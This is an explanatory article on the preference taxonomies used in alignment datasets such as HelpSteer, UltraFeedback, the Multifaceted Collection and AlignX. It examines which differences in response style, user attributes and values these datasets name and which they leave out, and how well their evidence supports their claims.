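# What preference taxonomies in alignment datasets include and what they leave out

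## What is a preference taxonomy, and where does it enter a dataset?

A preference taxonomy is a list of the ways in which a language model's answers, or people's wishes about those answers, can differ. Each entry is a preference dimension, such as length, formality, technical difficulty, warmth, or respect for religious tradition. Some taxonomies are short, flat lists, while others have a few broad headings that branch into thousands of finer entries. Researchers create them because they want models to serve people with different tastes and convictions, and because the data used to teach models what people like mostly contain people's choices without their reasons.

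### How choices train a model

A language model that has only learned to continue text will not reliably answer a question, so developers train it further, partly on human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps. First, developers teach the model to follow instructions. Next, they collect preference data and use them to train a reward model. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model.

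A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more candidate responses and a record of which response an annotator preferred. The annotator may be a person or a model standing in for one. The reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. In the usual form, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two such numbers gives the probability of a choice:

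P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being picked, and if A's score is 2 higher, the chance is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to predict the recorded choices as well as possible. A common alternative, direct preference optimization, needs no separate reward model and instead trains the language model itself to raise the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

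In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the three-step procedure at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as annotators and trained the reward model on rankings of outputs for some 33,000 prompts. Annotators preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. The researchers stated that the preferences were those of "a specific group of people", mostly the annotators and themselves. Preference training has since become one stage among several. Lambert lists it alongside instruction training and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and says it contributes mostly to style and to subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

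A single choice between two responses reveals little. Suppose someone writes to a model: "I have a good job offer in a city eight hours away, but my parents are in their late seventies. Should I go?" One response is brisk: "Take the job. You are entitled to your own life, and good offers are rare. Ring them every Sunday and keep some money aside for flights." The other is longer and gentler: "That sounds like a painful choice, and it is plain how much they mean to you. Your parents looked after you when you could not look after yourself, and they may now need the same from you. Before you answer the employer, ask whether you could do the work from home, look for something similar nearby, and talk with your brothers and sisters about what each of you can take on. Turning the offer down would not waste your life, and it would keep faith with the people who raised you."

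Suppose the annotator picks the longer response. It is nearly four times as long as the brisk one, is gentler, and puts duty to parents ahead of a career. The annotator may have chosen it for any of these features, or for two of them despite the third, but the dataset records the same choice in every case. A reward model trained on many such records will give higher scores to responses with whatever features tend to accompany the winners. Somebody has to name those features before anyone can describe or control them.

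### Four points of entry

A list of dimensions can enter a dataset through the annotators' scoring sheet, the instructions used to generate candidate responses, a user profile, or the categories researchers apply to the data afterward.

The oldest way for a taxonomy to enter a dataset is through the scoring sheet. Ouyang and colleagues wanted responses that were helpful, honest and harmless, and those criteria amount to a taxonomy of three dimensions. They give an annotator little help in choosing between the two responses about the job offer, since both offer help, neither misleads and neither does obvious harm. The sheet's format also matters, so two teams could use the same criteria and still train different models. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, found that five-point ratings reduced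 a model's toxicity about 22% more than yes-or-no ratings did, and that keeping raters' disagreements in the data reduced it roughly 53% more than settling them by majority vote.

A preference taxonomy can enter a dataset through the instructions given to the model that writes the responses. For *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) began with four dimensions (style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness), which they divided into 18 subdimensions and 107 specific preferences. They then had GPT-4 Turbo create three new combinations of preferences for each of about 66,000 requests. The same model turned each combination into a system message, a standing instruction placed ahead of the user's request, and wrote a response to fit it. The finished dataset has 6,027 subdimensions and almost 800,000 specific preferences.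 To make training pairs, the team marked the response written for a given system message as preferred and a response written for a different message as rejected, without asking an annotator to choose between them. Generating responses this way also limits what any later choice between them can reveal, because data cannot measure a preference about a feature that never varies between the candidate responses, as Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) explain in *What's in My Human Feedback?*.

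A profile, or persona, attaches the dimensions to a user. Zhang, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization of Large Language Models*, distinguish adapting a model to one user, to a type of user and to the general public. Personas are used for types of user, when data on any single person are scarce. The contents of profiles vary widely. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) generates its profiles from 14 general dimensions, such as music, food, transport and pets, and 16 more for finance, medicine, education and mental support. It deliberately excludes demographic and identity information because its subject is privacy. A profile of this kind could include the job-seeker's taste in films and tolerance for financial risk, but not their view of what children owe their parents.

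Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, write such a profile as a row of numbers, and their notation makes the cost of a missing entry easy to see. Each dimension gets a number p between −1 for strong dislike and 1 for strong liking. Each response gets a rating r on the same dimensions, whoever the reader may be. The user's overall judgement of a response is the sum of the products:

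R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + p_D r_D

For example, the two responses could be rated from 0 to 1 on length, warmth and duty to parents. In this invented case, the brisk response gets 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and the long one gets 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The reader dislikes long answers (−0.8), mildly enjoys warmth (0.2) and believes firmly in duty to parents (0.9). The weighted totals are 0.05 for the brisk response and 0.25 for the long one, so the formula correctly predicts that this reader wants the long one. Without the duty dimension, the totals become −0.04 and −0.56, and the formula wrongly predicts that the reader wants the brisk response, whose advice goes against their beliefs. The formula is also a simplification, because preferences can change with context. Guan and colleagues note that someone may want a professional manner in a technical discussion and an empathetic one in casual talk, although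 most studies hold each preference constant.

Researchers can also apply a list of preferences after the fact, to describe choices that people have already made. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) used a language model to suggest preferences that could explain each choice in 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. A typical result is "likes concise responses". Movva and colleagues first look for recurring differences between paired responses, then name them. Researchers can also apply a ready-made list to existing data. *PrefPalette* (2025) applied 19 dimensions, divided between norms of language use and cultural values, to preference pairs from 680 Reddit communities. The values came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic motives, which include tradition, conformity and self-direction.

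### Style, attributes and values

Taxonomies mix three kinds of entry. Response style is the length, format, tone and difficulty of an answer. An attribute is a fact about a person, such as age, country or being an eldest child. A value is a belief about what is good or what people ought to do, such as the belief that grown children should live near parents who need them. In the job offer example, the length and gentleness of the long response are style, and its view of what the writer owes the parents is a value. The parents' age and the writer's place in the family are attributes.

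The field's terms do not distinguish between these. Lee and colleagues use "value" for any quality a desirable response should have, so the "values" they attach to a question about Python include a code-centric format. A dataset can therefore contain hundreds of thousands of user "values" but little information about what people think is right.

Guan and colleagues class attributes such as age, gender and education as implicit signals, from which a system may guess at a preference that nobody has stated. Such guesses can easily be wrong. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that demographic labels help specify whose judgements to collect but do not explain why a given person holds a belief, and that people within one group often differ substantially. They regard recorded choices as stronger evidence of what people prefer, but note that respondents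 can choose only among the responses they are shown.

Language models can also favour style over values when the two conflict. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of responses to prompts such as whether family is important, varying the values and style of the responses independently. Six models judged the pairs using a user profile that combined a real survey respondent's answers with preferences about verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. In some pairs, one response matched only the user's values and the other matched only the user's preferred style. Without guidance on which mattered more, the judges favoured the stylistic match by an average margin of about 33%. The full profiles contained some 200 statements about values and only four about style, but the judges still favoured style when the researchers repeated the comparison with four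 of each. Because the responses were synthetic, the study doesn't show how strong this preference would be in ordinary conversations. The result is still a reason to count style and value entries separately when judging how much human variation a taxonomy covers.

### Three aims, three kinds of list

Pluralistic alignment means training or steering models to represent differing human views instead of one average view. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims. Overton pluralism means covering the range of reasonable views, steerable pluralism means following a view that someone specifies, and distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population gives it.

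To cover the range of reasonable answers, a taxonomy needs dimensions that separate answers by what they recommend. On the job offer, people might defend going, staying, going for two years, or moving the parents too. Ten versions of "take the job" in different tones would cover only one of these positions. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They warn that a badly drawn range produces false balance. Wu and Bodhwani therefore use two measures. Coverage is the share of people's views that the model's output includes, and validity is the share of views in the output that people support. A model that offered three of the four positions on the job, plus two that nobody supports, would have a coverage of 75% and a validity of 60%.

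If a model is meant to follow a stated view, its taxonomy must list things a user or developer can specify in advance, such as style ("keep it short"), attributes ("answer as a Catholic might") and values ("assume that family comes first"). Somebody must also decide which entries to disallow, such as hateful ones. Sorensen and colleagues expect broad entries to reduce complex perspectives to stereotypes. For example, a model might start praising filial duty once it learns the user's nationality. It has responded to the instruction, but judging whether it did so faithfully requires evidence from people of that nationality about what they think on the question.

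Matching the share of a population that gives each answer requires attributes that define the population and answers in countable categories. If half of a country would go, 30% would go on conditions and 20% would stay, the model should reproduce those proportions. Leaving out an attribute can hide the fact that a model gets every group wrong. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one with 80% in favour of an option and the other with 20%. A model that swaps the groups' opinions still matches the overall 50-50 split. The choice of population is also open to dispute. *PLURAL* (2026), a global dataset for value alignment, uses country averages as the target in its experiments but presents this as one option among several, since a model might instead adapt to individuals or smaller communities.

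Researchers have not pursued these aims evenly. Wu and Bodhwani collected 70 works on pluralistic alignment and neighbouring topics that were public by 14 October 2026. In 29 of them they found both a clear aim and an identifiable group of people whose judgements defined success. Some of the 29 fit more than one combination, which gives 38 entries:

| Aim | Population as a whole | Country or region | Subgroup |
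|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the range of views | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow a stated view | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Match a population's shares | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The authors assembled the corpus under their own search rules, had no second coder check the assignments, and do not present it as a census of the field. One of the zeros, for following a stated view at the level of a whole population, partly reflects how they defined the categories. Their rules also exclude well-known datasets such as PRISM, which records feedback from individual participants, and PERSONA, which uses invented users, because neither by itself establishes what a population thinks. The two zeros in the top row reflect a more definite gap, since none of the 29 works tests whether a model covers the answers that people of one country, age or faith regard as reasonable. Those answers could well differ on a question such as whether to leave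 ageing parents.

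## Which qualities of an answer do the lists name?

The lists that came with the first general-purpose preference datasets describe answers, whereas persona datasets such as AlignX describe the people who read them. Most items on the early lists are like correctness, which almost every reader wants, so rating them measures the quality of an answer and rarely shows how readers differ. A rating for length can show how readers differ, because some want a paragraph and others want the full background.

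### Lists of good qualities, 2022 to 2024

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset uses two criteria, helpful and harmless, but defines neither. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two responses at each turn and chose one using their own intuitions. In one set of conversations, they asked for help and picked the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response. The researchers told the workers that lying isn't helpful, but deliberately kept the method loose. They thought human feedback was most useful where people have complex intuitions that are hard to write down, and they hoped that varied data would make up for light checking.

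An undefined criterion lets workers apply their own values. A worker who believed in duty to parents could have called the longer answer about the job offer more helpful for that reason, although the record would not show it. The intuitions also came from few people, as about 20 workers in the United States accounted for some 80% of the data. Workers and Anthropic's own researchers agreed on only about 63% of choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Because the two kinds of data were separate, the company could also train models on helpfulness alone. *Constitutional AI* (2022) starts from such a model.

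*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 instead of crowdworkers and divided the overall judgement into four criteria: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Truthfulness means keeping to the facts and to the user's instructions. Honesty means knowing the limits of one's knowledge and admitting uncertainty. GPT-4 scored each of about 256,000 responses from 1 to 5 on every criterion, using a written description of each score.

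The team made this division to reduce ambiguity and so get steadier scores from GPT-4, not to capture how readers differ. When it trained a reward model on these scores alone, it averaged the four into a single number, so someone who cares far more about honesty than about helpfulness gets the same ranking as everyone else. Cui and colleagues write that enough preference data will reflect the annotators' intrinsic values, but the annotator in their dataset is GPT-4.

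NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets come closer to recording taste. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) objected that existing datasets did not specify what made one response more helpful than another, so a model could learn to favour long answers just for their length. Its annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

The team gave unusually explicit reasons for choosing these items. It included correctness and coherence because users need both to trust an answer, whatever the task. Complexity was included because people tend to trust experts, and verbosity because earlier studies had linked longer answers to human approval. The team left out creativity and humour, which volunteers in the Open Assistant project had rated. It argued that both may improve a story, but neither helps with sorting texts into categories, and both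 could do damage in a formal business setting. The Open Assistant ratings seemed to support this, since creativity correlated with overall quality at 0.34 and humour at −0.10.

Humour thus failed a test of whether it improves answers on average. A quality that half of readers love and half dislike would fail too, although a personalised model would need to account for it. The team called its list "not exhaustive". Correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explained 73% of the variation in helpfulness ratings, and the rest is some mixture of noise and whatever else the annotators cared about.

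*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the five attributes and increased the number of US-based annotators from about 200 to about 1,000, with at least three for each response. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.94, while that between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 to 0.06. The team welcomed the fall because a reward model should not learn that long answers are good in themselves. But a correlation near zero could mean that annotators did not care about length, that some liked long answers and others short ones, or that the right length depended on the question. The correlation alone does not show which explanation is right, and only the first would make length irrelevant to personalisation.

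### What HelpSteer3 changed

The 2025 successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), kept the list of qualities almost unchanged but used new annotators. There were more than 6,400 of them, from 77 countries and regions, including science graduates, software engineers and fluent speakers of languages other than English. The data cover 13 natural languages and 14 programming languages. For each pair, an annotator records one overall choice, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" in either direction, and explains it in 10 to 50 words.

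The annotators' guidelines keep the five ratings but rank them by priority, with helpfulness first, then correctness, then coherence. Length and difficulty of language, the attributes on which readers most plainly differ, come last. They should usually have no direct effect on the choice, and annotators may consider them only when two responses tie on everything else. When length is the tiebreaker, the shorter response should win.

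The rules for writing reasons also require annotators to avoid first-person statements such as "I think that" and to open each reason by stating which response is better. An annotator who simply prefers brief answers must therefore describe the longer answer's length as a fault.

Annotators still mentioned length. Wang and colleagues searched the annotators' written reasons for keywords and found words such as "concise" or "detailed" in 31.2% of them, compared with 49.4% for correctness, 49.5% for coherence and 9.2% for complexity. What annotators wrote about may not be what decided their choice, and "detailed" can praise an answer's substance as easily as its length. The search used only keywords for the five attributes, so it would have missed a reason about the advice itself, such as that one answer took the parents' needs seriously.

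The wider recruitment also had less effect on the English part than the total suggests. About 85% of the annotators for general requests were in the United States, Britain or Canada. Annotators for the multilingual part were spread much more widely, with the largest share, 12.9%, in China, but they worked from the same list.

### Opposed tastes

A dataset designed for personalisation needs dimensions where each end might appeal to some users. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses three such dimensions. For expertise, a user wants either an answer that a primary-school pupil could follow or one that only a doctoral student in the field could. For informativeness, the user wants either a brief answer or one with all the background, and for style, either a friendly, joking answer or an unfriendly one. Choosing one option from each pair gives eight kinds of user.

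The team trained a separate model for each of the six options, then averaged the parameters of the three that a given user wanted. This keeps the work manageable as the list grows, because n pairs need only 2n models to cover 2ⁿ combinations. Ten pairs, for example, would need 20 models to cover 1,024 combinations. The method isn't limited to three dimensions, and the researchers also tested it with further preferences that users write themselves.

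The paper gives a good reason to include more than presentation. It notes that people's preferences differ in meaning as well as in aesthetics, and cites opinion-poll research in support. Yet all six options concern response style. If a user who has chosen brief, friendly answers asks whether to leave their ageing parents, the model still decides which opinion to give.

Here too, GPT-4 made the choices instead of human annotators. Before each choice, it read one of the six options, then picked the response that fitted that option better. The resulting data can be used to test whether a model can apply a stated preference, but they are not evidence of how many people hold it.

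### Inside the Multifaceted Collection

The dataset that Lee and colleagues made with GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, the Multifaceted Collection, is the largest expansion of a list of this kind. Three of its four dimensions match those of *Personalized Soups*, which the team cites among its sources, with expertise renamed "background knowledge". The fourth is harmlessness. For the 18 subdimensions and the 107 seed preferences, which they wrote by hand, the researchers took ideas from studies of user intentions, machine personality, moral judgement, cultural alignment and the evaluation of language models. A count of their published keywords gives this structure:

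| Dimension | Subdimensions, with number of seed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Formality 2, clarity 2, conciseness 4, vividness 1, format 12, tone 45 | 66 |
| Background knowledge | Basic 1, novice 1, intermediate 1, advanced 1, expert 1 | 5 |
| Informativeness | Depth 3, creativity 6, efficiency 5, practicality 4 | 18 |
| Harmlessness | Accuracy 6, morality 2, trustworthiness 10 | 18 |

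Tone has 45 of the 107 seeds, and most of these name personality traits. A few, such as "polite", "funny" and "persuasive", are things a user might ask of an answer. Many more resemble the headings of a personality questionnaire, such as gregariousness, excitement-seeking, anxiety, immoderation and vulnerability. Few users are likely to want an anxious or self-pitying answer. The list also includes "liberalism", next to "openness to experience". In some personality inventories, liberalism is a facet of openness and refers to a readiness to question authority and tradition. It is an odd label for tone, and no seed names an attachment to tradition.

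Culture appears once, as the keyword "culturally inclusive". The only other entry under morality is "moral and ethical". Neither distinguishes one user's morality from another's. An inclusive answer to the job question might acknowledge that families see these things differently, but the keyword does not record which view the user holds. The researchers had consulted work on moral judgement and cultural alignment, but very few entries came from it.

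The number of preferences in GPT-4 Turbo's expansion follows from the procedure. Each request got three sets of preferences, and each set had one preference for each of four dimensions, making 12 per request. For 65,653 requests, that comes to about 788,000, close to the reported total of 797,904. Doubling the number of requests would have roughly doubled the number of preferences, even if people don't differ in any further way.

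The model could add subdimensions of its own, because its instructions listed examples followed by "etc.", and it produced thousands. But the four headings were fixed, a randomly drawn set of seeds served as the example, and every preference had to suit the request. The requests lean towards technical work, and more than a fifth come from a single collection of coding questions. The output therefore includes code with inline comments under style, basic Java syntax under background knowledge, algorithmic complexity under informativeness and script security under harmlessness. One entry describes a reader who knows about hotel amenities but not about Boston. Entries like these vary far more with the topic of the request than with the convictions of the person making it.

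Religion and culture appear in the published samples, but their meaning changes with the heading they are listed under. "Aware of the complexity of religions" is listed under background knowledge, as something a reader knows, and "culturally considerate and non-judgmental" is under harmlessness, as a way to avoid giving offence. None of the four headings obviously covers a user's own faith. The samples contain only five entries per subdimension, though, so the full dataset may include a preference for, say, advice grounded in Islamic teaching.

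Lee and colleagues measured the variety of the preferences in their dataset with ROUGE-L, which scores from 0 to 1 how far two texts share the same words in the same order. Preferences on the same dimension for the same request scored about 0.21 on average, which the team took as a sign of significant diversity. But a low score only shows that the wording differs, and two preferences with no words in common can express the same wish, as "keep it brief" and "use few words" do.

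The team chose the fixed headings deliberately. In a comparison on ten samples, it let GPT-4 Turbo write preferences freely. These were sometimes more specific to the topic, but some were irrelevant, such as an interest in nutrition for a maths problem about apples, and others gave away the solution. The headings prevented such errors. However, ten samples are weak evidence for a decision that shaped the whole dataset, and the irrelevant preferences could perhaps have been filtered out another way.

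Janus, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the collection, follows this sort of instruction well. Human judges found its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 66.4% of comparisons on preferences it had not seen before. However, GPT-4 Turbo also generated those new preferences, and the scoring guide had one part for each of the same four dimensions, so the result is weak evidence of how well Janus handles preferences outside them.

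The team also tested human variation more directly by comparing models' answers to opinion-survey and personality questions with those of people in the United States and Japan. Janus's answers were less similar to the human answers than its base model's were, but the loss of similarity was about half that of the standard instruction-tuned version of the same base model. Training on many preferences therefore still seems to narrow the range of a model's opinions, though less than ordinary training does.

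### How lists pass into later work

Later researchers often adopt an existing list, and its gaps come with it. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, wanted to stop a model from drifting towards a few favoured qualities when it trains repeatedly on its own output. Their remedy is to label the qualities behind the original choices and hold the share of each one steady. For the labels they took over the Multifaceted scheme and reduced it to five classes of five:

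- **Style:** clarity, conciseness, format, vividness, consistency
- **Tone:** formal, authoritative, sophisticated, engaging, familiar
- **Harmlessness:** sensitivity, safety, accuracy, morality, trustworthiness
- **Background knowledge:** basic, novice, intermediate, advanced, expert
- **Informativeness:** relevance, practicality, depth, creativity, efficiency

Almost all the personality traits are gone, and so is the keyword for culture. The entries for harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness come from GPT-4 Turbo's elaboration of the hand-written list, and are identical to the top five subdimensions that Lee and colleagues reported for the model's output. They include relevance, sensitivity and safety, none of which was a subdimension in the hand-written list.

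Kim and colleagues applied it to 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They asked GPT-4o why the preferred response had won and required it to select one option from every class, so it could not answer that harmlessness, for instance, was irrelevant. Depth accounted for 65% of the answers on informativeness. The paper describes the underlying choices as human preferences, but UltraFeedback's scores came from GPT-4. GPT-4o's answers are therefore guesses about why another model scored one response higher, and a third model had helped to supply the categories. The method holds steady only the qualities it labels, so a quality outside the 25 could still drift during training.

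Later papers have also repurposed HelpSteer's attributes. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses the five from HelpSteer2 as "diverse preference alignment targets", alongside a separate benchmark of moral values such as care. The paper's stated reason is that the dataset needed hardly any changes. But the attributes described what makes an answer helpful, and few users would want less of two of them, correctness and coherence. *ORBIT* (2026), a method for steering models without retraining them, takes helpfulness, coherence and verbosity from the original HelpSteer and reverses verbosity, so that shorter answers count as better. This again gives length a right direction, whereas *Personalized Soups* treats it as a matter of taste.

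UltraFeedback's criteria have spread further. In *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024), a model compares responses on honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, among other aspects. In one test in *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025), a response counts as correct if its UltraFeedback ratings for honesty and truthfulness are both full marks. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reuses the original instructions for writing and judging responses. In its appendix, the example instruction for "truthfulness" is to admit uncertainty and the one for "honesty" is never to make up facts, which reverses Cui and colleagues' definitions of the two terms.

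## Which differences between people do persona datasets name?

*From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes users on 90 dimensions in AlignX, one of the larger persona datasets. AlignX has over 1.3 million examples, each combining a persona with a post and two responses, one of which counts as preferred.

### The 90 dimensions of AlignX

| Source | Dimensions | Examples |
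|---|---|---|
| Basic demographics | 2 | Age group, gender |
| Big Five personality traits | 5 | Openness, agreeableness |
| Maslow's hierarchy of needs | 16 | Sleep, saving, recognition from others |
| Murray's system of needs | 17 | Order, autonomy, deference, nurturance |
| Earlier alignment research | 7 | Honesty, helpfulness, complexity |
| Interest tags on content platforms | 43 | Gaming, parenting, camping, weddings |

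The first four rows make up the 40 dimensions that the team attributes to psychology. The Big Five are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Abraham Maslow's 1943 theory ranks needs from basic ones, such as food and safety, to esteem and self-actualization, and Henry Murray compiled a longer list of psychological needs.

The team derived the 16 Maslow dimensions itself, and some are only loosely connected to the theory, such as whether a person invests aggressively or conservatively and whether they communicate concisely or in detail. The second is again about answer length, now under a psychological heading. A few entries leave out the detail that would make them useful. "Preference for a certain food" can only be "likes" or "dislikes", with no place to say which food, and the entries for living environment, knowledge area and learning style have the same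 problem.

Murray's needs come closest to capturing the difference between the two answers about the job offer. A strong need for autonomy seems to favour the brisk answer, and a strong need for nurturance, which includes caring for others, seems to favour the longer one. But a need is different from a belief about what one ought to do, since someone can long for independence and still think it would be wrong to leave. The interest tags are even further from such beliefs, because they show that a person enjoys reading about "parenting" or "culture" but not what the person thinks about it. The list also lacks several themes found in values surveys, including religious faith.

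### How the pipeline makes a user

Li and colleagues build the examples in five steps:

1. They take Reddit posts with comments from several people and discard the usernames. Reddit supplies about 93% of the examples, and the rest come from existing alignment datasets, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.
2. A language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, rates every comment on every dimension. For a personality trait it can answer high, low, or that the comment alone cannot show it.
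3. A clustering algorithm sorts the comments on each post into three groups with similar ratings.
4. The program picks two groups at random, draws one comment from each at random, and marks one of the two as preferred. If the preferred comment shows more of a quality than the other, the preference on that dimension is "positive". If it shows less, the preference is "negative", and if the ratings are equal it is "neutral".
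5. The team then constructs a user who would fit this preference. The language model reads both comments and describes someone likely to prefer the first. The program also searches other posts for 16 comments and 16 pairs of comments with similar ratings, which become the user's history.

The two comments are real and differ from each other, but nobody chooses between them. The user who prefers one of them is a composite, because the search selects the comments in that user's history by their ratings, regardless of who wrote them.

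The rating question also introduces the assumption that people prefer comments by people like themselves. In step 2 the model judges what a comment suggests about the *commenter's* neuroticism, for example, and in step 4 that judgment becomes a *reader's* preference. Sometimes people surely do prefer such comments, but an anxious person who writes about a job offer may well want a calm reply.

The description in step 5 can go far beyond the evidence. The instructions to the model include a worked example that teaches it to invent biographical detail. In the example, a woman posts that she does not want children and is tired of hearing that her student debt must be the reason. The preferred comment is by someone who mentions trying to find decent work and perhaps move out of their parents' home. The sample answer describes the person who would prefer this comment as a male founder of a technology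 start-up, although neither comment mentions a start-up.

### What AlignX can show about real people

To check the labels, the team had four people label 500 examples. The language model's labels matched their consensus 85% of the time, compared with 90% agreement among the people. On a smaller sample, GPT-4's labels matched the original ones in about 85% of cases. The annotators also gave the written descriptions an average of 8.8 out of 10 for qualities such as groundedness and lack of bias. These results suggest that the labels are a fair reading of the text. They can't confirm that a person who fits the description would prefer the marked comment, because the descriptions aren't of real people who could be asked.

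The test results point to the same weakness. AlignXpert, the team's model, identified the preferred comment in 91% of test cases when it received the written description, but in only about 59% when it received the comment history or the paired choices. Guessing would give 50%. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to clearer signals in the descriptions. Another possible explanation is that the model that wrote each description was given both comments and told which one was preferred, so the description may partly reveal the answer.

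PRISM offers a more independent test because its participants chose between models' answers themselves. A model trained with the better of the team's two methods matched their choices in 76.7% of cases after training on 7% of AlignX, but only 68.2% after training on all of it. Mistral-7B, which had no AlignX training, reached 66.9%, so training on more of the constructed users removed most of the benefit. Even this test is weak evidence about individual taste, because the team inspected PRISM's choices and found that most reflect widely shared preferences, such as for a friendlier answer.

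The published AlignX paper describes its personas as "inferred proxies", not verified self-reports, a warning absent from the preprint. It describes AlignX as mainly a testbed, which is a reasonable use. But like the data from *Personalized Soups*, AlignX can't show how common any preference is. It also can't show which preferences tend to occur in the same person.

### Low correlations between the dimensions

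Li and colleagues argue that the dimensions are largely independent because 99.65% of pairs have a correlation below 0.5. They conclude that "at least 89 independent dimensions comprehensively capture user personality". The correlation figure doesn't support the claim that at least 89 dimensions are independent, or the claim that they capture personality comprehensively.

Dimensions that correlate below 0.5 can still share a common cause. If ten dimensions all correlate at 0.4 with one another, a single underlying factor accounts for 46% of their total variation, even though every pair falls below the 0.5 cutoff. Finding the number of separate factors requires analyzing all the dimensions together.

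The labels are also mostly neutral, which lowers the correlations. Suppose two dimensions each have a non-neutral label in 5% of examples, split evenly between positive and negative, and 1% of examples have non-neutral labels on both. Even if the two labels always agree in that 1%, the correlation is only 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2. Overlaps in AlignX may be even rarer. The team's table for gender and the need for succorance (the wish to be cared for) includes about 8,000 examples with a label on both, well under 1% of the dataset.

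The one strong correlation in the paper, 0.86, is surprisingly between the need for abasement, which includes accepting blame and punishment, and the need for aggression, which includes punishing others. The paper suggests that both may express the same trait. The labelling model, Qwen2.5, may instead be reacting to harsh language and marking both. The definitions of abasement and deference both mention obedience to others, but the paper reports no strong correlation between them. These results may reflect how Qwen2.5 reads comments more than they reflect human personality.

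Comparing synthetic correlations with human ones would be more informative. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) did this for personality traits. In one existing set of synthetic personas, the correlations between traits differed from those in people by about 0.44 on average, which is a large error given that correlations range from −1 to 1. To correct this, the paper resamples personas until their traits match the results of a personality questionnaire with a million respondents.

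A list of 90 independent dimensions could still leave out religion, so independence would not establish coverage. The team added two dimensions in an experiment, witty versus serious and practical versus theoretical, and neither had a correlation above 0.1 with any of the original 90. The experiment showed that the model could adapt to something new, but also that the supposedly comprehensive list had missed two ordinary differences in taste.

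### Attributes from a census, the web and chat logs

*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) takes the demographics of its 1,586 synthetic Americans from the public microdata of the American Community Survey, a large survey by the US Census Bureau. Microdata are anonymised individual records, so they show which attributes occur together. Ordinary census tables usually give only separate totals for each attribute, a limit that *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) also points out.

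The rest of each profile is less grounded in data. The team generated Big Five traits from published probabilities, drew core values and quirks from a list it had compiled by hand, and asked GPT-4 to write the more open-ended parts. GPT-4 also removed about 8.5% of the demographic profiles as inconsistent, which probably excluded some impossible people but may also have excluded some unusual but realistic ones. The demographics follow American data fairly closely, but the values, which matter most on a question like the job offer, do not come from a survey of Americans' beliefs.

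The preferences in PERSONA are also constructed. GPT-4 answered each question without seeing a profile and then rewrote the answer to suit the persona, and the team assumed the persona would prefer the rewrite. When GPT-4 played the persona and chose between the two, it agreed 96% of the time, which is unsurprising since it had written both. In a more useful check, 80 people each imitated one of 20 personas. GPT-4's agreement with them was substantial, mostly 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But both the people and GPT-4 were imitating the personas. If they share a stereotype of an elderly Filipino American, their choices will match even if elderly Filipino Americans would choose differently.

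Persona Hub is far larger, but it was built to make synthetic training data more varied. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) present its billion personas in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*. According to the technology news site The Decoder, one method infers a persona from a web text and another creates further personas through their relationships with existing ones. Neither method needs a list of attributes, so each persona has whatever details the text or the model suggests. The team notes that a billion is about 13% of the world's population, but this compares only size. People who write little online, and whom others seldom write about, are unlikely to appear.

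*DEEPPERSONA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) goes to the other extreme, with a tree of 8,496 attribute nodes extracted from conversations with chatbots. GPT-4.1-mini first picked out 62,224 questions and answers that personal information could improve. The team set 12 broad headings by hand, including demographics, health and core values, and the model filled in finer attributes beneath them, such as lifestyle, then food preference, then vegan. The team then merged similar entries.

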